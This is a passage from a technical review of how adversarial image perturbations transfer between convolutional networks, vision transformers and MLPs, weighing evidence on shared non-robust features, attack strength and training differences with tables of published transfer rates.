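The 0 to 4% and 13 to 40% figures are for the same five networks. They probably differ because the attacks head for different wrong classes. An untargeted attack pushes an image toward whichever class is easiest to reach, and that class tends to be the same in different networks. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of VGG-16, and the first wrong label that all three ResNets gave was "orange". Farther from the photograph, the labels differed even among the ResNets. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane that Liu and colleagues mapped. A target chosen at random will usually lie outside such a region, so the attack has to move the image farther, and small differences between the networks can have a larger effect.

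Waseda and colleagues measured how often networks make the same mistakes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class dataset. They separated the images that didn't fool the destination from those that produced the source's wrong label and those that produced a different wrong label. Most of the images that fooled the destination produced the source's label, and across destinations, the rate of fooling and the rate of matching wrong labels had a correlation above 0.99. This supports inferring shared features from a successful transfer. But even two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, which differed only through chance events in training, gave different wrong labels to about 20% of class-targeted images on STL-10 when the attack took a single step. Larger alterations to the images led to more matching mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

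### Many directions, only some of them shared

Researchers can also compare two networks' gradients directly. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between the ResNets and 0.01 to 0.02 between the other pairs, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. These values are larger than chance, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Most untargeted images transferred even though the cosines were so small.

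Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer part of an explanation in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. If the budget is large enough, an alteration can fool a network without following its gradient closely. Suppose a step of length m along the gradient is just enough to fool the network, and the budget allows steps of length L. As long as the network behaves roughly linearly, a step of length L will also work in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α = m/L. They prove that up to 1/α² such directions can be perpendicular to one another (rounded down, and limited by the number of input dimensions). If the budget is five times the necessary length, α is 0.2 and up to 25 such directions can be mutually perpendicular. Two networks may share some of these directions even if their gradients point in different directions.

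They counted such directions on MNIST's handwritten digits, using untargeted attacks. Between two networks without convolutions, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the destination. Between two CNNs, about 15 directions fooled the source and 2 of these transferred. Most of the directions that fooled one CNN therefore failed on the other, although the single direction that follows the source's gradient transferred 68% of the time. Transfer can depend heavily on the direction of the attack, even within one family of networks.

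The distance an attack moves an image can also make a transfer fail. Along the attack direction, the average digit lay 1.64 from the point where the source network changed its label, and the points where two undefended networks changed theirs were only 0.32 apart. An alteration of length 5 goes past both points, but one that stops as soon as it fools the source may not reach the other network's boundary. Waseda and colleagues tried two attacks of this second kind, CW and DeepFool, on CIFAR-10. The altered images hardly transferred between networks, and they didn't even transfer to the source network as it was at epoch 80 of its 100 epochs of training. It would be absurd to conclude that the network learned largely different features in the last 20 epochs.

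*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a related pattern among copies of one CNN, Inception v3, that differed in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The attack methods that fooled the source model most reliably seemed to transfer less well to the other copies. Fitting an alteration too closely to one model's weights makes it less likely to fool other models.

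### Learning from mislabelled images

The best evidence that transferable alterations contain real features comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until a standard ResNet-50 gave it a particular wrong label, and then stored the image under that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a slightly noisy picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been only quirks of the first network, this training would not have helped the new network classify ordinary photographs.

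When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which all images of one class received the same wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that relies on visible dog features will call the dogs in the test set frogs, so relying on visible features lowers its accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version.

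To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how many of ResNet-50's non-robust features an architecture tends to pick up. But five architectures is a small sample, and none was a vision transformer, since ViT appeared the following year.

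Ilyas and colleagues say that an adversarial image should transfer to classifiers that use the same features "in a similar manner". This condition matters for the 2021 inference because a failed transfer could mean either that the destination classifier lacks the features or that it uses them differently. Waseda and colleagues showed that classifiers can use the same features differently. They altered CIFAR-10 images to make two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights give different wrong labels, both chosen in advance, and succeeded for more than 90% of the images. They then repeated the relabelling experiment once with each network's labels. New ResNet-18s trained on the altered images reached 50.1% accuracy on ordinary test images with one set of labels and 59.2% with the other. The altered images therefore contained useful features of both wrong classes, and each original network had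 given more weight to the features of a different class.

One result of theirs points the other way. For the pair of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, a new VGG-16 trained on VGG-16's labels reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2% on the same images, which is no better than guessing. Perhaps VGG-16 picks up features here that ResNet-18 does not, but a single result like this can have other causes, such as unsuitable training settings. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original relabelling experiment, say in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that some of the features behind adversarial examples may be "only learnable by certain architectures". Their theory is therefore compatible with transformers and CNNs learning different features, but it doesn't predict that they do.

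### Alterations that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that transfer can fail almost completely between networks that have every reason to share their features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack steers the first network, f, to the target class t while keeping the other ten, f_i, on the correct class y. It minimizes

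L(f, x, t) + E_i[L(f_i, x, y)],

where E_i is the average over the ten. He then tried the images on a freshly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. An ordinary class-targeted attack with a budget of 8/255 had transferred to this network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's version fooled its source about as often as before (98.6% instead of 99.6%), but its transfer rate was 0.8%.

That is lower than the standard ResNet-50's rate on ViT, even though the two networks here had the same architecture, data and training recipe. Their features didn't change between the two attacks, so the transfer rate must depend on which part of the source network the attack exploits. Nakkiran models the gradient as the sum of a component that contains real features of the target class and a random component specific to one network. An ordinary attack follows both, while his attack tries to follow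 only the random one.

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with his own images. A new network trained on images from the ordinary attack classified 23.7% of the normal test images correctly, but one trained on images from his attack classified only 2.5% correctly. The second network learned the visible content under the wrong names, and its answers matched the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, so the alterations evidently contained nothing worth learning. Nakkiran adds a toy problem in which a network has to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A ResNet-18 that fits these wrong labels becomes so fragile that a change of 0.01 per pixel flips its answer on almost every test image, although a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. The problem has no non-robust features, so the fragility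 comes from overfitting.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and argue that it supports their view. Nakkiran's images don't transfer and networks can't learn from them, which is what the group would expect if transfer depends on useful features. When they added his dataset to their comparison of learning and transfer, it fell on the same trend line.

The reply is convincing, but only about the images. An image that fails to transfer probably contains few features that the destination network uses. The two networks may still have many features in common, because the attack may have used an unrepresentative subset of the source network's features. Nakkiran's result doesn't show that this happened with ViT, since nobody designed the standard attacks of 2021 to avoid shared features. It does show that the transfer rate can be near zero without any difference in what the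 networks have learned.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* raises a different objection, about the way networks learn. The paper built training sets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. It trained new networks on these sets by four methods: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to recognize two altered versions of one picture as the same), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Each network's score was the accuracy of a simple linear classifier placed on top of it, divided by the accuracy after training on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while the non-robust features worked well with labels but fell to 0.307 with the least favorable method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust features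 scored 0.645 with labels and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

Adversarial images followed the same division. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one had learned from labels and the other by contrastive learning. Among these CNNs, the training method affected transfer more than the architecture did.

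The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues on their own terms, since they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, which is the relevant sense for two networks trained on the same labels. But it matters for interpreting failed transfers between networks trained in different ways. CLIP's training on captioned pictures was also contrastive, so adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels might well fail to steer it even if CLIP's image encoder were a CNN. The failure would then reflect a real difference in non-robust features, caused by training rather than attention. The robust features could still be much the same.

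### When a failure does count

Transfer sometimes fails because the models use different features. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a clear example with two simple models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. One adds up weighted pixels, and the other can also use products of two pixels. On ordinary digits, both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then added a mark to two pixels in the middle of every image, with opposite signs for a 3 and equal signs for a 7. The product of those pixels identifies the digit, but the model that only adds can't use it. After training on the marked images, each model was still easy to fool with adversarial images made for it, but those images didn't fool the other model.

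The inference is sound here because the other explanations are ruled out. Both models are vulnerable, so the transfer didn't fail because the target model was too robust. Adversarial images transferred in both directions between the two kinds of model before the mark was added, which shows that nothing else about the models prevents transfer. The researchers also know which feature each model relies on because they added it themselves.

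We don't have such knowledge of ordinary networks, but an experiment can approach the same conditions by checking that a direct attack on the destination network succeeds within the same budget and toward the same class. Without this check, we can't tell a network like the one with weights of 0.5 from one that uses entirely different inputs. The 2021 experiment ran no direct attack on ViT. However, images from the source at ε = 0.1 steered ViT a third of the time, so ViT can be steered at that budget at least sometimes, though it may still be harder to steer than the CNNs.

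The images also have to fool a second copy of the source, trained in the same way from different starting weights. How often they do so is the baseline, such as Nakkiran's 52.1%. If the baseline between two standard ResNet-50s were only 10%, a rate of 4% on a transformer would be unremarkable, but if it were 90%, the 4% would need an explanation. Tramèr and colleagues recommend counting only images that both networks originally classified correctly and that fooled the source, which excludes ordinary errors and failed attacks.

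A failed transfer is stronger evidence of different features if it persists under better attacks. Liu and colleagues raised the transfer rate from at most 2% to 46% by changing only the attack, so a failure with one method and one source network is a poor basis for a claim about networks. Larger perturbation budgets make it easier to distinguish weak responses from absent ones. It also helps to record how far the target class's score rises in the destination network, and how often the two networks make the same mistake under untargeted attacks, because either can reveal shared features when another class has beaten the target.

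If a transfer still fails under all these conditions, the two networks very probably differ in the features that small alterations can change. This difference can be attributed to architecture only if both networks also learned from the same data with the same objective. Even then, the failure does not show whether the destination network lacks the source's patterns or gives them less weight. It also provides little evidence about robust features, because an attack within the budget barely changes them.

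## Do attacks from convolutional networks fail only on transformers?

If the failure of 2021 reflects a divide between transformers and CNNs, better attacks made with an ordinary CNN should still fail on transformers, and attacks made with one CNN should mostly work on another. Researchers have since published dozens of stronger attacks and often report results for both CNNs and transformers, so we can check both predictions.

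### Better attacks from a standard CNN

Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, compared ten class-targeted attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the usual budget of 16/255, 300 steps and the logit loss. The destinations were CNNs and five transformers: ViT, the hybrids LeViT and ConViT, and two designs called Twins and PiT, which shrink their maps from stage to stage as a CNN does. The weakest attack was DI, and the strongest was their own, RDI-FTM-E. These are the transfer rates for two CNN sources, in percent:

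| Destination | Type | ResNet-50, weakest attack | ResNet-50, strongest | Inception-v3, weakest | Inception-v3, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 74.7 | 91.4 | 5.0 | 54.4 |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 63.2 | 88.1 | 2.9 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 56.4 | 88.6 | 2.4 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | (source) | (source) | 3.4 | 40.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 29.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 51.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | CNN | 27.8 | 85.4 | 1.8 | 37.1 |
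| Inception-v4 | CNN | 9.4 | 69.3 | 4.2 | 59.2 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 9.0 | 73.4 | (source) | (source) |
| Inception ResNet-v2 | CNN | 5.6 | 56.9 | 3.0 | 52.4 |
| Xception | CNN | 5.5 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| LeViT | transformer | 3.5 | 58.6 | 0.3 | 32.7 |
| PiT | transformer | 1.7 | 34.9 | 0.1 | 20.4 |
| Twins | transformer | 1.5 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| ConViT | transformer | 0.4 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
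| ViT | transformer | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the source, the number of successes against LeViT rose from 35 in 1,000 with the weakest attack to 586 with the strongest. This was level with Xception and slightly above Inception ResNet-v2, so the failure on LeViT was almost entirely due to the weak attack. Successes against ViT rose only from 2 to 68. Whether the gap between ViT and the CNNs shrank depends on how it is measured. The success rate against Xception was more than 25 times the rate against ViT with the weakest attack and about nine times with the strongest, but the difference between the two rates grew from 5 percentage points to 53.

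The 3.9% that Springer and colleagues measured on ViT was not unusually low by this standard, since only four of the ten attacks here did better. However, the two experiments may not have used the same ViT weights.

Liang and colleagues also generated adversarial images using DenseNet-121, and these transferred much like those from ResNet-50. From the weakest attack to the strongest, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 4.2% on ViT, from 1.1% to 26.7% on PiT and from 3.0% to 43.4% on LeViT. The difficulty of fooling ViT is therefore not specific to images from ResNet-50.

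Attacking two CNNs at once helped much more. With RDI-FTM-E, images made with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 together steered ViT to the target class 18.4% of the time, more than the sum of the separate rates (6.8% and 3.8%). A version that used more computation reached 27.3% on ViT and 79.2% on LeViT, compared with 78.2% on Xception. These images were made without a transformer, so some patterns that push both CNNs toward a class must push ViT toward it too, much as Liu and colleagues found among CNNs alone.

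### The same failure between CNNs

Attacks can also transfer poorly between CNNs. With the weakest attack, images made using Inception-v3 steered the other nine CNNs only 1.8 to 5.0% of the time. The rate on Inception-v4, a later version of the same design, was 4.2%, about what the standard ResNet-50 achieved on ViT in 2021. The strongest attack raised the Inception-v4 rate to 59.2%.

The Inception-v3 columns also contain the best evidence in these tables for a divide between CNNs and transformers. With both attacks, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fool every CNN more often than any transformer, though the gap is narrow in one case (34.2% for VGG-16 and 32.7% for LeViT). Attacks from Inception-v3 transfer poorly to all the models, but they transfer even less well to transformers.

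*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that targeted attacks can almost always fail between CNNs. A cross-entropy attack on VGG-16 made ResNet-50 choose the target class 0.3% of the time, DenseNet-121 0.5% of the time, and Inception-v3 for none of 1,000 images. The paper also tests attacks on Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shrinks its feature map in stages. It compares six attacks, each with and without an addition of its own. Swin chose the target class more often than the CNN Inception-v3 did in 11 of the 12 comparisons when the source was ResNet-50, and in all 12 when the source was VGG-16.

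They attribute such failures to networks relying on different image regions for the same class, which has little to do with architecture families. They identified these regions with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image on which a class score depends. In one example, they altered a photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as a marmoset based on its lower part, but ResNet-50's marmoset score depended on a region farther to the right, and it did not classify the picture as a marmoset. Across 200 images, the regions that mattered to VGG-16 covered only 25 to 38% of those that mattered to three other CNNs. Their addition spreads evidence for the target class over the whole picture. This raised the coverage to between 50 and 65%, and the rate of transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 rose from 0.3% to 16.4%.

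If this explanation is right, a destination model can have the relevant feature and still fail to predict the target class because the evidence is in the wrong place. The addition could also help in other ways, for example by making the attack depend less on one exact view of the image, so the rise in the transfer rate doesn't prove the explanation. Misplaced evidence is still a plausible cause of failure that doesn't require different features, and it isn't specific to transformers. With the logit attack on ResNet-50, the addition multiplied the transfer rate by 2.5 on Inception-v3, 3.4 on ViT and about 2 on two other transformers.

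### Plain transformers, hybrids and MLPs

The differences among transformers are as large as those between transformers and CNNs. For each of the three CNN sources, the strongest attack succeeded eight to ten times as often on LeViT as on ViT. Zeng and colleagues found a similar spread in success rates for the logit attack when they used ResNet-50 as the source: 2.7% on ViT, 6.0% on PiT and 16.0% on Visformer, a hybrid that uses convolutions in its early stages. Their addition to the attack raised the rates to 9.2%, 13.4% and 32.2%. They noted that ViT and PiT resist much better than Visformer but left the reason to future work.

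A larger comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that also ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings. These are four of their class-targeted results with ResNet-50 as the source, in percent:

| Destination | Type | SU | CFM | Everywhere | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | CNN | 7.0 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 88.6 |
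| VGG-16 | CNN | 6.2 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 2.8 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 79.4 |
| Visformer | transformer | 13.6 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 93.6 |
| Swin | transformer | 4.3 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 84.3 |
| PiT | transformer | 2.7 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.9 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 41.5 |

The review tested 16 such attacks that change either the image transformation or the attacker's loss. In 14 of them, Visformer classified images as the target class more often than any of the three CNNs did. ViT did so least often in all 16. The results mainly separate ViT from the other models, rather than transformers from CNNs.

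Convolutional content explains part of this order. LeViT and Visformer begin with convolutions and are the easiest transformers to fool, while ViT, whose only convolution is its patch step, is the hardest. But ConViT doesn't fit, because it has convolution-like attention layers and yet attacks from ResNet-50 fooled it only 13.6% of the time, far less often than PiT or Twins. Whether a network shrinks its grid of patches fits the order better. ViT and ConViT keep the same grid throughout, whereas LeViT, Visformer, PiT, Twins and Swin all shrink it in stages, as CNNs do. However, this pattern comes from only seven networks, and with so few it is easy to find some property that matches the order after the fact.

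Swin-T's staged design can't by itself explain why it is consistently easier to fool than ViT in the comparisons that use it. The larger Swin-B has the same design, but attacks in two studies fooled it about as often as ViT-B. Both studies used untargeted images and half the usual budget. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made the images with ResNet-50, and their best attack fooled Swin-B 21.8% of the time and ViT-B 21.7%. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) reported rates of 25.8% and 25.4%.

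Training is the other obvious explanation, and comparing DeiT-B with ViT-B tests it fairly directly. The two have nearly the same architecture, but DeiT-B's developers designed its training recipe to need only ImageNet images. The best attack of Li and colleagues fooled DeiT-B twice as often as ViT-B (43.5% and 21.7%), while the best stand-alone attack of Wu and Luo fooled them about equally often (24.6% and 25.4%). So neither the amount of convolution in a model nor its training consistently predicts how often attacks fool it, at least in comparisons where size, pretraining data and several other things also vary.

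Attacks from convolutional networks can also fail on networks without attention. Wu and Luo tested three MLPs, which mix information between patches through fully connected layers and use neither attention nor ordinary convolution filters. A standard attack on ResNet-50 fooled the MLPs 10.9 to 11.6% of the time, nearly as rarely as it fooled four transformers (5.9 to 7.9%). It fooled DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, 58.6% of the time.

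Wu and Luo suggest that CNNs neglect relations between distant parts of an image, on which transformers and MLPs rely. To make distant parts interact, they shuffled values within ResNet-50's feature maps during the attack. This raised the attack's success rate on ViT-B from 6.8% to 28.0%, which is consistent with their explanation, but the rate on DenseNet-121, a CNN, rose by just as many percentage points (from 58.6% to 80.1%). The shuffling that produced these figures also exchanged only neighboring values. Shuffling across the whole map, which should create far more long-range interaction, raised the rate on ViT-B only to 18.3%, and the neighbor version consistently did better in their tests of different settings. The method may work simply because it keeps the attack from fitting one network too closely, as many other successful methods do.

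### When any wrong label counts

In Li and colleagues' untargeted tests, the gap between transformers and some CNNs was clearer with a stronger attack. The simplest attack fooled the four transformers 3.6 to 5.9% of the time and two of the CNNs, PNASNet and Inception-v3, only 12.8% and 15.6% of the time. The best attack fooled these two CNNs 77.6% and 73.1% of the time, but the transformers only 21.7 to 43.5% of the time.

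The same experiment included a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The best attack fooled it 11.0% of the time, about half as often as it fooled ViT-B, even though the attack images were made using a standard ResNet-50. A CNN can therefore resist attacks from a CNN with the same architecture better than a transformer does.

Newer attacks have closed most of the untargeted gap. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a basic attack on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 7.5% of the time and VGG-16 36.5%. The strongest attack, OPS, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time and every other standard network they tested at least 95%. This doesn't show that OPS moves the networks in the same direction. Its class-targeted version made ViT predict the chosen class only 13.0% of the time, and the three CNNs 19.7 to 27.3%. Most of OPS's untargeted success seems to come from making the correct class harder to recognize.

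In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce smoother alterations than usual. Images made with ResNet-50 fooled PiT, Swin and Visformer 91 to 92% of the time. They fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, 82.9% of the time and ViT 71.3%. Images made with VGG-16 fooled ViT 93.7% of the time. Most attacks forbid changes beyond 16/255, but this one only penalizes them, which somewhat inflates its success rates. Even so, its largest gains over earlier attacks were on transformers. Shaar and colleagues attribute these gains to smooth, coarse patterns that both families use, whereas ordinary attacks mostly add fine noise.

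Under a strict perturbation budget, ViT usually remains the hardest network to fool. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) generated adversarial images on ResNet-50 using eight attacks, each with and without the paper's own improvement, and tested them on five CNNs, ViT-B/16, Swin-T and an MLP. ViT-B/16 had the lowest attack success rate in all 16 cases, between 29.3% and 55.8%. The MLP was only slightly easier to fool, at 34.4% to 61.8%. The images were selected because ResNet-50 classified them correctly, with no such requirement for the tested networks, so some of these successes are ordinary mistakes.

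### How much of the 2021 failure remains

In 2021, attacks from the standard ResNet-50 steered ViT about a tenth as often as they steered the median CNN (3.9% versus 41.8%). With the strongest attack in Liang and colleagues, the ratio is about one to twelve (6.8% versus 84.3%). With L2T in the 2026 benchmark, it is about one to two (41.5% versus 80.5%). The estimate of how much of the failure on ViT came from the attack therefore varies widely depending on which tables one uses.

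Better attacks explain only part of this disagreement, because results for the same attacks also differ between the two sets of tables. CFM reached 84.7% on VGG-16 and 4.3% on ViT in the first set, but 54.2% and 21.6% in the second. SU fell from 67.9% to 6.2% on VGG-16, while its rate on ViT stayed below 1% in both. Both sets used a ResNet-50 as the source, with the same budget and number of steps. Implementation details may account for some of the difference, but the source's weights are a likely cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the newer public weights for ResNets, which come from training with stronger augmentation. If they used these weights, part of what looked like a property of CNNs in 2021 was due to one way of training ResNet-50.

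The best attacks crafted on an ordinary CNN steer LeViT, Visformer and Swin-T to a chosen class, or fool them, about as often as they do other CNNs. The claim that non-robust CNNs and transformers have largely different features is therefore too broad to cover these networks. ConViT, though also a hybrid, is still much harder to steer than any of the CNNs. The choice of attack explains much of the near-zero rate for the plain ViT, since a single ResNet-50 is now enough to make ViT choose a particular class out of a thousand for two images in five. A gap of about a factor of two or more remains in the class-targeted results with every CNN source and nearly every attack.

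Experiments with CNN sources alone can't show whether ViT resists images from CNNs in particular or any image made to produce a chosen class. However, Liang and colleagues got ViT to predict the target class 40.3% of the time with images made on LeViT, six times as often as with the same attack on ResNet-50.

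## Could training differences explain the gap instead of architecture?

Adversarial examples made on LeViT may fool ViT more often than those made on ResNet-50 because LeViT and ViT both use attention. But transformers also tend to be trained in a similar way, which differs from how the older CNNs were trained, and experiments with pretrained networks can't separate the two explanations.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a large difference in training. A standard ResNet-50 trains for about 100 epochs, and its only regularization is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. DeiT usually trains for 300 epochs with a different optimizer. Its training recipe also distorts the images at random, blends them with one another, erases parts of them and skips random layers of the network. The original ViT trains first on a much larger image collection.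 Many comparisons also ignore size, although ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and ViT-B has about 86 million.

### How augmentation weakens a source

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, kept the architectures fixed and changed only the training of the source. Their sources were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and their destinations were four CNNs with ordinary training. They tested four kinds of augmentation at several strengths:

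- Cutout blanks out a random part of the image and keeps the label. The blank region measured up to 8×8 pixels at the weakest setting and up to 24×24 at the strongest, on images of 32×32.
- Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel, b·x₁ + (1 − b)·x₂, where b is a random number between 0 and 1. It blends the labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat counts as 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat.
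- CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and divides the label between the two classes.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone and softens the label. The true class gets 1 − p instead of 1, and the other classes share the remaining p, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

Mixup and CutMix altered a training image with a probability of 10% at the weakest setting and 90% at the strongest. These are the class-targeted transfer rates for a budget of 16/255, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

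| Training of the source | ResNet-50, weakest setting | ResNet-50, strongest | DenseNet-121, weakest | DenseNet-121, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | | 85.4 | |
| Cutout | 52.8 | 29.1 | 82.1 | 48.5 |
| Mixup | 28.0 | 10.8 | 50.9 | 16.9 |
| CutMix | 16.4 | 4.2 | 29.6 | 4.7 |
| Label smoothing | 15.4 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

Using CutMix on about one training image in ten lowered the targeted transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 16.4%, and using it on nine in ten lowered the rate to 4.2%. The last figure is close to the 3.9% reported in 2021 for transfer from a standard ResNet-50 to ViT, even though every network in this experiment is a CNN. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this experiment used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A destination network that picks a wrong class at random will pick the target one time in nine, so chance may account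 for part of the 4.2%.

A source model's accuracy doesn't show that its adversarial examples will transfer poorly. The strongest augmentations produced the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, but also the source models whose adversarial examples transferred worst.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial images made on the standard source steered DenseNet-121 60.3% of the time, compared with 9.4% for weak CutMix and 2.5% for strong CutMix. The sources all started as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues applied CutMix only when fine-tuning them on the ten classes. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have replaced most of what these networks had learned, so the transfer rate probably fell much further than the feature overlap did.

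### Different features, or just a poor source?

Part of the change is in what the networks respond to. The gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 had an average cosine similarity of 0.141. Training the ResNet-18 with CutMix, Mixup or label smoothing lowered this to between 0.035 and 0.047. Cutout, the only one of the four methods that alters images without changing the labels, lowered it only to 0.103. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on altered data makes a network's gradients less aligned with those of networks trained on the original data, and that altering the labels probably does more harm than altering the images.

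If that were the whole story, two networks with the same augmentation should transfer well to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the VGG16 destinations with augmentation as well:

| Training of the destination | Gradient cosine, standard source | Gradient cosine, matching source | Class-targeted rate, standard source | Class-targeted rate, matching source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
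| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 38.8% | 32.9% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 42.4% | 14.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 34.6% | 11.9% |

In every row, the source trained like the destination has the more similar gradient but the lower transfer rate. The contrast is greatest for Mixup. The gradients of two Mixup networks are four times as similar as those of a standard network and a Mixup network, but attacks from the standard source succeed more than twice as often. Augmented networks are poor sources even against networks with the same training, so their low transfer rates don't show that they lack the destination's features.

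The destinations were not especially resistant either. A ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues had regularized in two ways, to make it a better source, steered the CutMix-trained VGG16 83.6% of the time. (Their explanation involves the smoothness of the source, which also matters for slightly robust networks.)

This limits how much augmentation can explain about the 2021 result, which used a standard ResNet-50 as the source and ViT as the destination. The closest match in these tables is a standard source with an augmented destination, with rates of 34.6 to 42.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't state the budget for those rates. If it was 8/255, the standard source steered an ordinary VGG16 32.7% of the time, so augmentation made the destination no harder to steer. If it was 16/255, the ordinary rate was 53.5%, and augmentation lowered it by a fifth to a third. Either effect is much smaller than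 the tenfold gap between ViT and the median CNN, although ViT's training differs by more than one augmentation, and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

The effect on sources helps more to explain the disagreement between the newer benchmarks. The attack SU steered VGG-16 far less often in Wang, Ge and colleagues' tables than in Liang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' results would predict such a large drop if Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 weights trained with stronger augmentation. But those results don't explain why another attack, CFM, did better on ViT in Wang, Ge and colleagues' tables. Perhaps stronger augmentation made the source's gradient more like ViT's, as Mixup did for the matching pair above, and in this case the added similarity outweighed the loss in strength.

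Training also affects how well transformers work as sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the default recipe, with large-scale pretraining and strong augmentation, makes ViT a worse source. They compared the usual ViT-B/16 with one trained from scratch on ImageNet by sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. In an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, images from the usual ViT-B/16 fooled six CNNs between 23.8 and 50.0% of the time. Images from the SAM version fooled each of them more often, between 40.5 and 75.2% of the time, even though this network was less accurate (80.2% instead of 84.5%). The comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation, since the two networks also differ in pretraining and training method. But the same architecture can evidently be a much better or worse source depending on how it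 was trained, so a weak result from one set of ViT weights is weak evidence about the effect of attention.

### Pretraining on more images

Many public ViTs are pretrained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. Learning to distinguish so many classes may produce features that training on the smaller dataset would not. If the CNNs in a comparison were trained only on the smaller dataset, the ViTs' extra training data could explain a transfer gap.

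Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, report that adversarial images transfer remarkably poorly between transformers and CNNs. Their experiments included BiT (Big Transfer), a group of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K like the ViTs, so their tables also give some idea of what pretraining does. They made untargeted adversarial images with an ordinary ResNet-50, at a budget of about 16/255, from photographs that source and destination both classified correctly. The table lists the share that each destination still classified correctly afterwards, in percent:

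| Destination | Type | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | CNN | no | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | CNN | yes | 61.6 | 44.7 |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | CNN | yes | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | yes | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | yes | 82.3 | 81.2 |

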